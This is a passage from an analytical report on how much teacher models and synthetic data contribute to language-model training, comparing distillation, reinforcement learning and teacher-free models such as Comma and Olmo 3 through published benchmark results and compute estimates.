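Two studies of a synthetic corpus called SYNTH show how much the test can matter. *It's All Training* (2026) compared models with 600 million parameters that differed only in their pretraining text. The one trained on SYNTH beat two trained on Wikipedia and educational PDFs by 16–17 points on multiple-choice questions and 11–14 points on open-ended ones, after those two had received some post-training to teach them the answer format. Yet when Niklaus and colleagues tested SYNTH, it scored 10.0, below three of the four web collections they tried. They used a larger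 student, different questions and no post-training, and they trained for only 21 billion tokens, compared with about 155 billion in *It's All Training*. SYNTH contains many examples of following instructions and answering questions, so part of its lead may be an advantage that web-trained models normally gain later.

### How strong the generator has to be

A developer who wants rewritten text doesn't seem to need a frontier model. Three studies varied the size of the model that did the rewriting and kept the student the same:

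| Study | Generators compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 3B, 8B and 70B | 8B beat 3B, and 70B was equal or worse |
| *BeyondWeb* | 1B, 3B and 8B | 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%, against 45.5% without a generator |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | 13.8, 15.3, 15.1, 14.7 and 14.8, against 11.8 without a generator |

The three studies differ on whether the useful limit on generator size is nearer 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, but in all of them the gains from a larger generator level off far below the size of a frontier model. Niklaus and colleagues repeated the test with students of up to 6.2 billion parameters. The largest student scored 16.9 with text from the 1-billion-parameter generator and 16.7 with text from the 27-billion-parameter one. Scores varied by up to about 0.5 between random seeds, so this difference could be noise.

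A likely reason is that the source text already contains the facts. The generator only has to restate them in a form that is easier to learn from, which is a different skill from doing well on benchmarks. When DatologyAI compared four generators of 7 to 14 billion parameters, OLMo-2-7B produced the most useful text despite having the lowest benchmark accuracy.

Variety in a teacher's outputs may matter more than accuracy. Niklaus and colleagues asked two 1.7-billion-parameter models to turn pages into maths problems with solutions. Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, but 115 of its 1,000 outputs began with the same words. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 gave complete solutions in only 68% of its outputs, yet student models learned more from them.

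Small generators are also cheap to run. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours on H100s, while an earlier project used about 352,000 chip-hours to produce 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model. At $3 per chip-hour, the price in the nanochat example, the first would cost about $44,000 and the second about $1.1 million.

However, a 4-billion-parameter generator did better than a 1-billion-parameter one when both were given a complicated prompt that asked them to plan before rewriting. *BeyondWeb* also cautions that larger generators probably have advantages in knowledge and reasoning that harder benchmarks might reveal.

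A small generator may also depend on a large model indirectly. Google trained two small models in its Gemma 2 family by distillation, and Niklaus and colleagues used models from the next Gemma generation. The experiments don't show how good the small generators would have been if no larger model had existed.

### Teachers that developers make themselves

Other experiments use no outside models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to get the most from a fixed 200 million tokens of web text when compute is unlimited. They trained a 300-million-parameter model, had it generate text without a prompt, and trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of the real and generated text. The second model's loss was about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained in the ordinary way.

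To express such gains as data, Kim and colleagues fit a curve to the baseline's loss at several amounts of text and find the amount D′ at which the curve reaches the improved loss. The saving is D′ / D, where D is the amount used. The conversion of Lu and Liu's results above works the same way, but with a straight line between two points instead of a fitted curve. Applying the curve's published exponent and limit to the drop from 3.57 to 3.43 gives a saving of about 1.5×. That is close to the benefit of the best teachers in Lu and Liu's study, even though this teacher was no larger than its student and had been trained on no additional text.

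An ensemble, in which several models combine their predictions, made a better teacher. Eight 300-million-parameter models together had a loss of 3.32, and a single student trained on text they generated reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement. But text was so scarce in this experiment that even a single model of this size did best when trained on all of it 16 times, and the experiment did not count the compute used to train the teachers.

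Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, tried a related idea at a larger scale. They paired similar documents in the training data, such as a research paper and code that implements it. They trained a model to write one document of each pair from the other, then used it to generate new documents for pretraining. In the larger of two experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens but had access to only 50 billion tokens of real text. Adding the synthetic documents worked better than repeating the real text 20 times, and closed a significant part of the gap to a model with 20 times as much unique text. Yang and colleagues matched the number of tokens each model trained on, so the comparison doesn't count the compute used to generate the documents.

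A developer who lost access to outside teachers could therefore still benefit somewhat from synthetic data. These methods mostly address a shortage of text, though, so a follower with plenty of unused web text needs them less.

### From small students to current models

All of these students are tiny by current standards. Training Lu and Liu's main student took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took more than 7,000 times as many. Even Yang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model took about 1/200 as many operations as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

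The evidence also conflicts on how the benefit changes with scale:

- Busbridge and colleagues' formula implies that a teacher's advantage disappears as a student of a given size trains for longer, but that larger students keep it for longer.
- Kang and colleagues found synthetic text less favourable for larger models than for larger amounts of data.
- *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found the opposite for size. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter student by more than that of a 300-million-parameter one. But both students had only 200 million tokens of real text, and a larger model may simply suffer more from such a shortage.
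- *BeyondWeb* beat lightly filtered web text by about 7 points with students of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

Extrapolation makes the disagreement worse. Kang and colleagues used their fitted curves to estimate the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. This loss was lower for every mixture of web and synthetic text than for web text alone. Taken literally, a student limited to unfiltered web pages could never reach some levels of performance, and the teacher effect at those levels would be infinite. The estimate comes from models of at most 3 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues say the trends need testing above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

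None of these experiments used a frontier teacher, which is the bigger limitation for our purposes. The largest generator in the comparisons of generator size had 70 billion parameters, and the largest teacher that supplied probabilities had fewer than 13 billion. The researchers mostly evaluated students on perplexity, reading comprehension and fairly simple questions, for which the source text often contains the necessary information. A page about number theory doesn't usually contain the solution to a new competition problem, so a model that writes such solutions for a student has to solve the problems itself. The finding that small generators are good enough may not hold for that kind of text, which developers use heavily in post-training and now sometimes add towards the end of pretraining.

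## What happens when the teacher is removed from post-training?

In post-training, a teacher often provides full solutions to hard problems, which the student would otherwise have to find by trial and error. The main experiments therefore start with the same model and compare two ways of improving its reasoning: reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and training on solutions from a model that can already solve them. The student with a teacher usually scores higher after less training, but it is harder to determine how much compute this saves overall.

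### One base model trained in two ways

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the best-known comparison. DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that had been through pretraining only. One copy learned by RL alone, on problems in maths, code and science. It made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step for more than 10,000 steps, or about 5 million attempts in all. DeepSeek fine-tuned the other copy, without any RL, on 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model R1, going through them two or three times.

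The table shows both copies' scores on AIME (an American mathematics competition for schools), MATH and GPQA. It also includes Alibaba's ordinary chat version of the same model, which does not reason at length before answering. That version's scores come from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

| Test | Ordinary version | RL alone | Trained on R1's outputs | Part of the gain that RL alone achieved |
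|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 18.8% | 47.0% | 72.6% | 52% |
| MATH | 84.6% | 91.6% | 94.3% | 72% |
| GPQA | 49.5% | 55.0% | 62.1% | 44% |

The last column is a rough calculation, because the two companies ran their tests separately. It suggests that about half of the improvement, or somewhat more, comes from learning to reason at length, which a model can learn through RL without a teacher. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, scores were 40.2% with RL alone and 57.2% with training on R1's outputs.

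DeepSeek's comparison used the same base model for both methods but different amounts of computation. If the attempts averaged 8,000 tokens each, the RL run would have taken about 10²² FLOP, and the fine-tuning about a fifth of that. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the teacher. DeepSeek puts R1's post-training at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, excluding the pretraining of R1's base model. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 of those hours, so a developer who already had R1 could produce a similar dataset for around $10,000.

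DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from distillation than from RL alone. But it also trained a large model, R1-Zero, by RL without first fine-tuning it on examples. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, close to the finished R1's 79.8% and above the 72.6% of the 32-billion-parameter distilled student.

R1-Zero may not have needed much more training compute than that student. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, its pretraining comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and RL adds a few per cent. Qwen2.5-32B would have taken 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Alibaba trained it on the same 18 trillion tokens as its 72-billion-parameter model. A better base model seems to have made up for the missing teacher on this test at roughly the same compute, but not on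 LiveCodeBench, where R1-Zero scored 50.0% and the student 57.2%.

R1-Zero also had some exposure to teachers. DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data to pretraining, but it found many answers written by OpenAI's models on the web pages it used. To rule out reasoning traces from o1 or its successors, DeepSeek repeated the RL experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1. The model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary version. RL can therefore teach some reasoning without any examples from a reasoning model, although DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored much higher, at 55.5%.

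In earlier trials, two small general-purpose models, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, wrote longer and longer answers but began repeating themselves and made no meaningful progress on AIME. This is one reason to expect teachers to matter most to developers who want a capability in a small, cheap model.

### A tenth of the GPU-hours

Alibaba ran a similar comparison on its own 8-billion-parameter model and reported the computing time. It started from a version already trained on the written answers of larger Qwen3 models, then continued with either RL or on-policy distillation from a larger model. Both runs used only maths and code questions.

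| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | not given |
| Plus RL | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave higher scores than RL with a tenth of the GPU-hours, so the teacher effect at this stage is at least 10×. It is probably larger, since the distilled model must have passed RL's final scores before its training ended. The GPU-hours do not include training the teacher, which Alibaba was building anyway. Because the starting point was itself a distilled model, the experiment shows only the effect of removing the teacher from the last stage, not how the 8-billion-parameter model would do with no teacher at all.

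This stage is a small part of the total. Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each GPU performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, the whole RL run would take 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.5% of pretraining. A tenfold saving on the RL run would therefore barely change the cost of the model.

How much total compute the teacher saves depends on whether RL without it would eventually reach the distilled model's scores. If RL could do so by running ten times longer, removing the teacher from the last stage would raise total compute by only about 15%. If RL stopped improving first, the developer would have to pretrain a larger or better model, and training without the teacher might take several times as much compute.

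Alibaba offers some evidence that RL can improve a model only up to a point. It measured the share of problems that each model solved at least once in 64 attempts. RL left this share unchanged, at 90.0% for AIME 2024 and 83.3% for AIME 2025, while distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. Alibaba concludes that the teacher expanded the range of solutions the student could find, whereas RL only made the student more reliable at finding those already within its range. However, each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the gain from distillation was one problem on each year's exam.

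A later experiment suggests that at least some of the teacher's advantage is speed. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) compares RL with a new form of on-policy distillation, using a 1.7-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher already trained with some RL on the same task. With distillation, the student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to over 41% within 150 updates. With RL, it had reached only about 25% by then, but it was still improving and got to 35% after 240 updates. The same experiments show that distillation can go wrong. On a logic puzzle called Knights and Knaves, a student trained with standard on-policy distillation collapsed midway through training and never fully caught up with its teacher.

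### Converting the gain into pretraining compute

Epoch AI estimated how much R1 helped its students by comparing their scores with the amount of pretraining that models usually need to reach the same level. The apparent saving in pretraining was several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. The students' scores by size help to explain the difference. The figures in brackets show the gain in percentage points over Alibaba's ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

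| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% (+53.8) | 94.3% (+9.7) | 62.1% (+12.6) |
| 14-billion | 69.7% (+54.5) | 93.9% (+10.5) | 59.1% (+13.6) |
| 7-billion | 55.5% (+46.4) | 92.8% (+15.2) | 49.1% (+12.7) |
| 1.5-billion | 28.9% (+28.0) | 83.9% (+28.9) | 33.8% (+4.0) |

Smaller students keep less of what R1 can do, especially on AIME and GPQA. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities. The smallest student also gains less over an ordinary model than larger students do on AIME and GPQA, but it gains more on MATH, because small ordinary models have more room to improve there. Part of the gain for the two smallest students comes from their base models rather than from R1. DeepSeek built them on versions of Qwen2.5 that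 Alibaba had specialised in maths, while the ordinary models in the comparison are general-purpose.

The conversion varies so much partly because MATH scores hardly rise with size among ordinary models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models scored 83.4% with 14 billion parameters, 84.6% with 32 billion and 83.6% with 72 billion. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.9%, so it matches a model between 9 and 21 times its size. Its 7-billion-parameter student scored 92.8%, well above all three Qwen models. Estimating how much pretraining would be needed to reach that score requires extending a nearly flat curve up to 92.8%, so the estimate can be almost arbitrarily large.

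On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter student scores between the ordinary models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so it matches a model two to five times its size. If those models all trained on the same amount of text, the same ratios apply to pretraining compute. The larger students score above all the ordinary models on GPQA too, which makes any single conversion factor unreliable.

Another difference is that MATH's competition problems mostly require careful work over many steps, which R1's examples demonstrate, while GPQA questions also require knowledge of physics, chemistry or biology. A model learns that knowledge mainly in pretraining and needs enough parameters to store it. The smallest student scored 83.9% on MATH, against 74.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but 33.8% on GPQA, against 49.9% for GPT-4o and about 25% for random guessing. DeepSeek also took its post-training maths questions from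 past competitions, so they resembled the ones in MATH.

Most importantly, the ordinary models are a poor baseline because they do not reason at length. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by RL alone scored 91.6% on MATH, also well above every ordinary Qwen2.5 model. By the same method, RL without a teacher would appear to save an enormous amount of pretraining. Much of R1's apparent effect on MATH comes from reasoning at length, which a developer can obtain with or without a teacher.

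According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the students were fine-tuned on written examples, which followers can also get from a closed model. Epoch AI instead describes the students as learning from R1's token probabilities.

### Does the best student need the best teacher?

R1 was close to the frontier when DeepSeek made these students. The project behind *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested whether a somewhat weaker teacher would do. The researchers gave the same questions to three open-weight reasoning models, collected 31,600 examples from each, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They averaged the students' scores over eight tests of maths, code and science:

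| Teacher | Student's average after code examples | Student's average after maths examples |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (Microsoft) | 29.0% | 30.6% |

QwQ-32B produced better students than R1 did, although R1 itself beats QwQ-32B by 8 to 23 points on three of the tests the researchers cite. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, was a far worse teacher, and the student trained on its code examples scored only 0.5% on the code tests. That score probably reflects a mismatch in style or format more than a lack of knowledge, but it shows that developers cannot use just any model as a teacher.

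The choice of questions mattered more than the choice between R1 and QwQ-32B. When R1 wrote all the answers, the student trained on the best source of code questions averaged 17 points higher than the one trained on the worst. The researchers used models from a frontier company, OpenAI, to write some of the questions and select the most useful ones, but these were small models such as GPT-4o-mini rather than the company's strongest.

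The researchers then used QwQ-32B to build a set of 1.2 million examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1. We can't attribute the difference to the teacher, because the new model was also trained on more examples and started from a different base model. Still, better training data more than made up for using a teacher with lower benchmark scores.

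QwQ-32B was itself a strong model, though, scoring 79.5% on AIME 2024, almost the same as R1. The experiment shows that a developer didn't need the strongest available teacher, but it didn't test a teacher two years behind the frontier.

For some tasks, the best teacher is a simple algorithm rather than a language model. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied software that decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's requests, such as sending a file to an outside address. A language model has to name a minimal set of facts that forces the decision. It cannot see the rules, but it has 30 turns to test altered requests or check whether a set of facts is sufficient. An algorithm solves this perfectly by starting with all ten facts and removing each one that is unnecessary.

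Arunkumar and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 148 worked examples from the algorithm and another on 148 correct solutions by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Across three training runs, the models trained on the algorithm's examples found an exact answer in 69% to 97% of cases, and those trained on Claude's solutions did so in 36% to 53%. A student trained on 2,000 of the algorithm's examples reached 92%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no training on the task but was given a hint to keep its answer short, reached 81%, though the test was too small to establish that the student was better.

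The student had learned a routine for one set of rules. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 48% on three other sets, while Haiku got every case right. With 148 examples each, the Claude-taught students did slightly better on the new rules than the algorithm-taught ones in all three runs. Frontier models may therefore teach something more general, even when they are worse at teaching a specific procedure. Few capabilities that developers care about have a simple algorithm to replace the teacher.

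### Teachers made from the student

A developer can also make a teacher out of the student itself. This is now common in **multi-teacher on-policy distillation**, which combines several specialised models into one. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe it in three stages:

1. Fine-tune a base model on examples from many domains.
2. Make several copies and train each by RL in a single domain, such as maths or software engineering.
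3. Go back to the model from the first stage and use on-policy distillation on questions from all the domains, with the matching specialist as the teacher for each question.

The specialists are as large as the student, and their extra skill comes from RL. Ma and colleagues tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in three domains, using a scale where 0 is the student's starting level and 1 is the specialists' level. The method reached 0.94, compared with 0.88 for RL on all the domains together without specialist teachers and 0.82 for fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers.

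Removing these teachers therefore reduces final performance only slightly. The student learns much faster with them, though. It needs about 25,000 to 30,000 samples each for instruction following and software engineering, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 each for joint RL. But these counts exclude the RL used to train the specialists, so they don't show a saving in total compute.

Xiaomi used the method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model that beat its specialists on five of the seven tests that Ma and colleagues report. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says the model matches or exceeds its strongest teacher in most domains. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among other models whose developers have adopted the method. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each.

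It is less clear that the token-by-token scoring is essential. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which careful fine-tuning on the specialists' answers worked just as well, and merging the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gains. If those results hold, most of the value comes from the RL in the second stage. The first stage may still involve an outside teacher, if its examples come from another company's model.

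Self-distillation can also replace an outside teacher. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained two versions of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to reason about finance. One learned from text written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the other learned from its own answers, which it had corrected using hints about its mistakes. The two versions did equally well in every training run. Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, a company that markets AI for finance, and the result covers one narrow domain. The method also requires knowing where the model went wrong, which is easier to identify in a calculation than in an essay.

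### Does distillation matter less as RL grows?

*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (Lambert, August 2026) argues that teachers are becoming less important in post-training. Developers mainly use a stronger model's outputs for late pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, to give the student its first reasoning habits. Before developers scaled up RL, this early stage supplied most of the improvement over the base model. Now they follow it with a long process of generating and filtering more data, running extensive RL and often combining specialist models.

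Lambert also doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest American models as graders during RL, because it would cost too much and the grades would be too noisy to help much. Even for supervised fine-tuning, the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and the OpenThoughts and Olmo 3 teams have struggled to update their recipes to use stronger ones. But Lambert thinks a first set of solutions from a frontier model is probably very useful in new domains, such as the research-level physics problems of the CritPt benchmark, on which American companies are far ahead.

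The opposing view is that RL depends on the teacher's examples, even if they contribute little directly, because RL works only if the student sometimes succeeds. If the teacher's examples produce the first successes, part of the gain credited to RL would disappear without them. The teacher's share of the final score could then shrink even though training without the teacher would still take just as much compute.

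Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model gives some support to both views. Alibaba first fine-tuned the 235-billion-parameter model on selected solutions from the much smaller QwQ-32B, and kept this stage short to avoid limiting what the model could learn from RL. The model scored 70.1% on AIME 2024 at the start of RL. After 170 steps on just under 4,000 problems, it scored 85.1%, above QwQ-32B's 79.5%. So a small teacher was enough for the start, and RL took the student past it. But Alibaba did not report what the same RL would have achieved without QwQ-32B's solutions.

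DeepSeek comes closer to that comparison, since R1-Zero and R1 share a base model and only R1 was fine-tuned before RL, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. After fine-tuning, the model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, and RL raised this to 74.0%, below R1-Zero's 77.9%. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 57.5% after fine-tuning and 63.5% after RL, compared with 50.0% for R1-Zero. The examples apparently helped with code but not with maths. The comparison isn't clean, because DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance in a separate test.

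Small models seem to need training on a teacher's answers before RL more than large models do. DeepSeek's early RL trials failed on small general-purpose models, whereas Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter model, which was first trained on a teacher's answers, improved from 55.0% to 67.6% through RL. DeepSeek reached only 47.0% with RL alone on a model four times the size. Alibaba's base model was newer and was pretrained on twice as much text, so the teacher accounts for only part of the difference.

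RL does not always improve a student much, even from a good starting point. When Arunkumar and colleagues applied RL to a student that had learned from Claude's solutions, its accuracy rose by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. The run lasted just 25 steps, but the reward was exact, so grading errors can't explain the result.

These results fit Lambert's view best for large models and familiar subjects, where an older or smaller teacher can provide the starting examples. They are weaker evidence about small models, or about new domains where only a frontier model can solve the problems. A direct test would train copies of one base model on examples from a frontier model, an older model, human experts or the student itself, and then apply the same RL to each copy. If the scores converged as RL continued, the frontier teacher would only have saved early RL steps. More RL would not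 reduce the need for that teacher if the copies with weaker starts never caught up.

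## Do open-weight models trained without frontier outputs fall behind?

The experiments in the last two sections remove the teacher from one stage of training. We would need complete models that never learned from another model's outputs to see how a developer would fare without a teacher at any stage, and hardly any recent model qualifies. The ones that come closest trail the leaders, but their developers also used less compute and less text, so we can't tell from the gap how much teachers contribute.

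### Can any current model count as teacher-free?

Outsiders can check what went into a model only if its developer publishes the training data. Most of the leading open-weight families, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, are released without it, as Lambert explains in *Open Language Models* (2026). Developers who do release their data include the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which makes the Olmo models, and the Marin project. Lambert's list of fully open models that matter for research begins with BLOOM, from July 2022. BLOOM came out four months before ChatGPT, so it could not have been trained on ChatGPT's answers, but it is far too old to compete with current models. The newest model on the list, Olmo 3 from November 2025, had many teacher models.

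Ai2 used other models to help choose Olmo 3's web pages, as was done for FineWeb-Edu. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier trained to recognise good text, partly on collections of chatbot conversations. Ai2 used it to sort web pages into 20 levels of quality within each of 24 topics, and repeated the best pages up to seven times. A page that resembles a good chatbot answer was therefore more likely to enter the training data, perhaps several times.

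Developers also pick up model-written answers by accident when they crawl the web, as DeepSeek did for V3, the base model for R1. Olmo 3's training data includes web pages up to the end of 2024, so it probably contains such answers too. Developers can't reliably remove them, because people rarely label chatbot text when they post it.

A developer who builds on somebody else's base model also benefits from any teacher models used to train it. Alibaba has not released the training data for Qwen2.5, so even the RL-only experiments in the last section may have built on solutions that another model wrote.

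Olmo 3 RL-Zero had no teacher to imitate in post-training, but its success depended on teacher models' outputs in its earlier training. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter base model by RL alone, in one version on about 13,300 maths problems, and its AIME scores rose sharply within a few hundred steps. But the base model had already trained on about 8 billion tokens of reasoning traces, many of them from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google models. When Ettinger and colleagues tried the same kind of RL on two early base models, the one with too little reasoning data did not learn to write longer answers, go back over mistakes or check its work.

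Chatbots sometimes introduce themselves by a rival's name. This suggests that their training data included the rival's answers or text about the rival, which a web crawl could have picked up. People often take the mistake as proof of distillation, but it doesn't show whether the developer collected the text deliberately, how much there was, or whether it made the model more capable.

A model's correct use of its own name proves even less about what it was trained on. Ettinger and colleagues filtered Olmo 3's fine-tuning data to remove examples that mentioned other developers, along with reasoning traces that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. They also added 290 prompts about Olmo's identity. Olmo 3 may therefore never call itself Qwen or DeepSeek, although it trained on a great deal of text from both.

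### Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text

Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, has the least teacher data of the recent models here. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) trained it to test whether a developer could make a good model using only public-domain and openly licensed text. They collected eight terabytes from 30 kinds of source, such as research papers, government documents, old books and code. They avoided model-written text because it is unclear whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on copyrighted work.

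Even Comma is not entirely free of other models' influence. Kandpal and colleagues removed the noisiest web pages with a classifier from the DataComp-LM project, whose approach Ai2 also followed for Olmo 3, and selected code with classifiers from Hugging Face's SmolLM2 project. The filtered web pages and code make up about 22% of Comma's training tokens. Some of the web pages date from 2024, so they may also include a few chatbot answers.

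Kandpal and colleagues trained one version of Comma on 1 trillion tokens and another on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token version beat other models of the same size and token budget, including Meta's original Llama, on more than half of the tests. The 2-trillion-token version was competitive with Llama 2. Both trailed Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B on most tests, but Alibaba trained that model on 36 trillion tokens, and Kandpal and colleagues say the comparison is not reliable. By the usual rule of thumb, Qwen 3 8B used about 20 times as much compute as the 2-trillion-token version of Comma.

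The comparison with Llama could be read as evidence that progress depends heavily on teachers. Llama came out in February 2023 and Comma in June 2025. If the training compute needed for a given capability had fallen 3× a year without teachers, Comma should have needed only about a thirteenth of Llama's compute to match it. Comma used about the same amount as Llama and did only somewhat better.

However, a separate experiment suggests that licences explain part of this. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different collection. Comma's data beat every other openly licensed collection, but FineWeb, which isn't limited to open licences, gave the best results on most tests. It was especially strong on common-sense tests such as HellaSwag. Openly licensed text includes few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport, which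 seem to help on HellaSwag. A developer who uses only openly licensed text therefore loses some performance, even when the alternative contains no teacher-written text either.

Comma's training also had to reuse a lot of text. The 2-trillion-token version was trained on some sources up to 16 times, and Kandpal and colleagues doubt it is the best model one could train on the Common Pile with that budget.

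### Olmo 3 and its many teachers

Ai2 used other models at every stage of training Olmo 3 and disclosed how. The table covers Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering. Midtraining, a short stage at the end of pretraining, uses more carefully chosen text.

| Stage | Amount of data | What other models did |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Nearly 6 trillion tokens | Provided examples for the quality filter and screened scientific documents for personal information |
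| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Wrote or rewrote maths, code, questions and reasoning traces |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.3 million examples | Wrote reasoning and answers, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs of answers | Wrote a good answer (Qwen 3 32B) and a bad one (Qwen 3 0.6B) for each question |
| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 questions | Graded open-ended answers (Qwen 3 32B) and rewrote some questions (GPT-4.1) |

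Model-written text made up more than half of the midtraining data but only about 1% of all pretraining and midtraining tokens. The models used to generate it included several generations of Qwen, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini. The fine-tuning set added about 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects.

Few of these teachers were much stronger than the finished student. QwQ-32B, the main teacher for maths and code, is the same size as the larger Olmo 3 model. That model scored 73.5% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on the teachers' answers, and 80.6% after preference training and RL. Further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen 3 32B made it worse, and Ettinger and colleagues concluded that it had little left to learn by imitation. The same answers did help in preference training, where the model learned to favour them over much worse answers from a tiny Qwen 3 model.

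Ai2 says that Olmo 3 Think is "narrowing the gap" to Qwen 3 32B after training on about six times fewer tokens. Epoch AI goes further, saying that it outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks. An updated version, Olmo 3.1, was ahead of Qwen 3 32B on 7 of the 16 benchmarks in Ai2's main comparison. A few of them show how uneven the results are:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
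|---|---|---|
| MATH | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3% | 90.2% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 86.4% | 88.8% |
| GPQA | 57.5% | 67.3% |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1% | 37.3% |

Olmo does well at competition maths and following instructions, but it is ten points behind Qwen 3 on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. A student as broadly capable as Qwen 3 would presumably have needed more than a sixth of Qwen 3's training tokens.

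### Is six times an upper bound on distillation's gain?

Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in training tokens as an upper bound on distillation's contribution, because the reduction came from Ai2's whole recipe, and better web pages or training methods may account for some of it. The two models have nearly the same number of parameters, so one-sixth as many tokens also means about one-sixth as much training compute.

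Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 both had teachers, so the sixfold gap in compute between them is not an upper bound on the teacher effect. Alibaba used older Qwen models to write synthetic text for Qwen 3's pretraining, and relied on teachers in post-training too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that teachers cut Qwen 3's compute by 5× and Olmo 3's by 10×. The difference in teachers would then explain only 2× of the sixfold gap, yet Olmo 3 would need ten times as much compute without its teachers, well above the supposed bound.

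Part of Olmo 3's efficiency may also come from Qwen 3. Qwen models rewrote maths pages for midtraining, and Qwen 3 32B, the model Olmo 3 is compared with, supplied preferred answers and graded attempts. Ai2 could therefore benefit from Alibaba's training on 36 trillion tokens, but the sixfold figure leaves out the compute Alibaba used for it.

It also leaves out the computation needed to run the teachers. Ai2 spent 56 days on the original 32-billion-parameter model using 1,024 chips. That is about 1.4 million chip-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 an hour. The team also used millions of chip-hours to generate synthetic data, though on different chips and for more than this one model. Including a fair share of that work could shrink the sixfold saving considerably.

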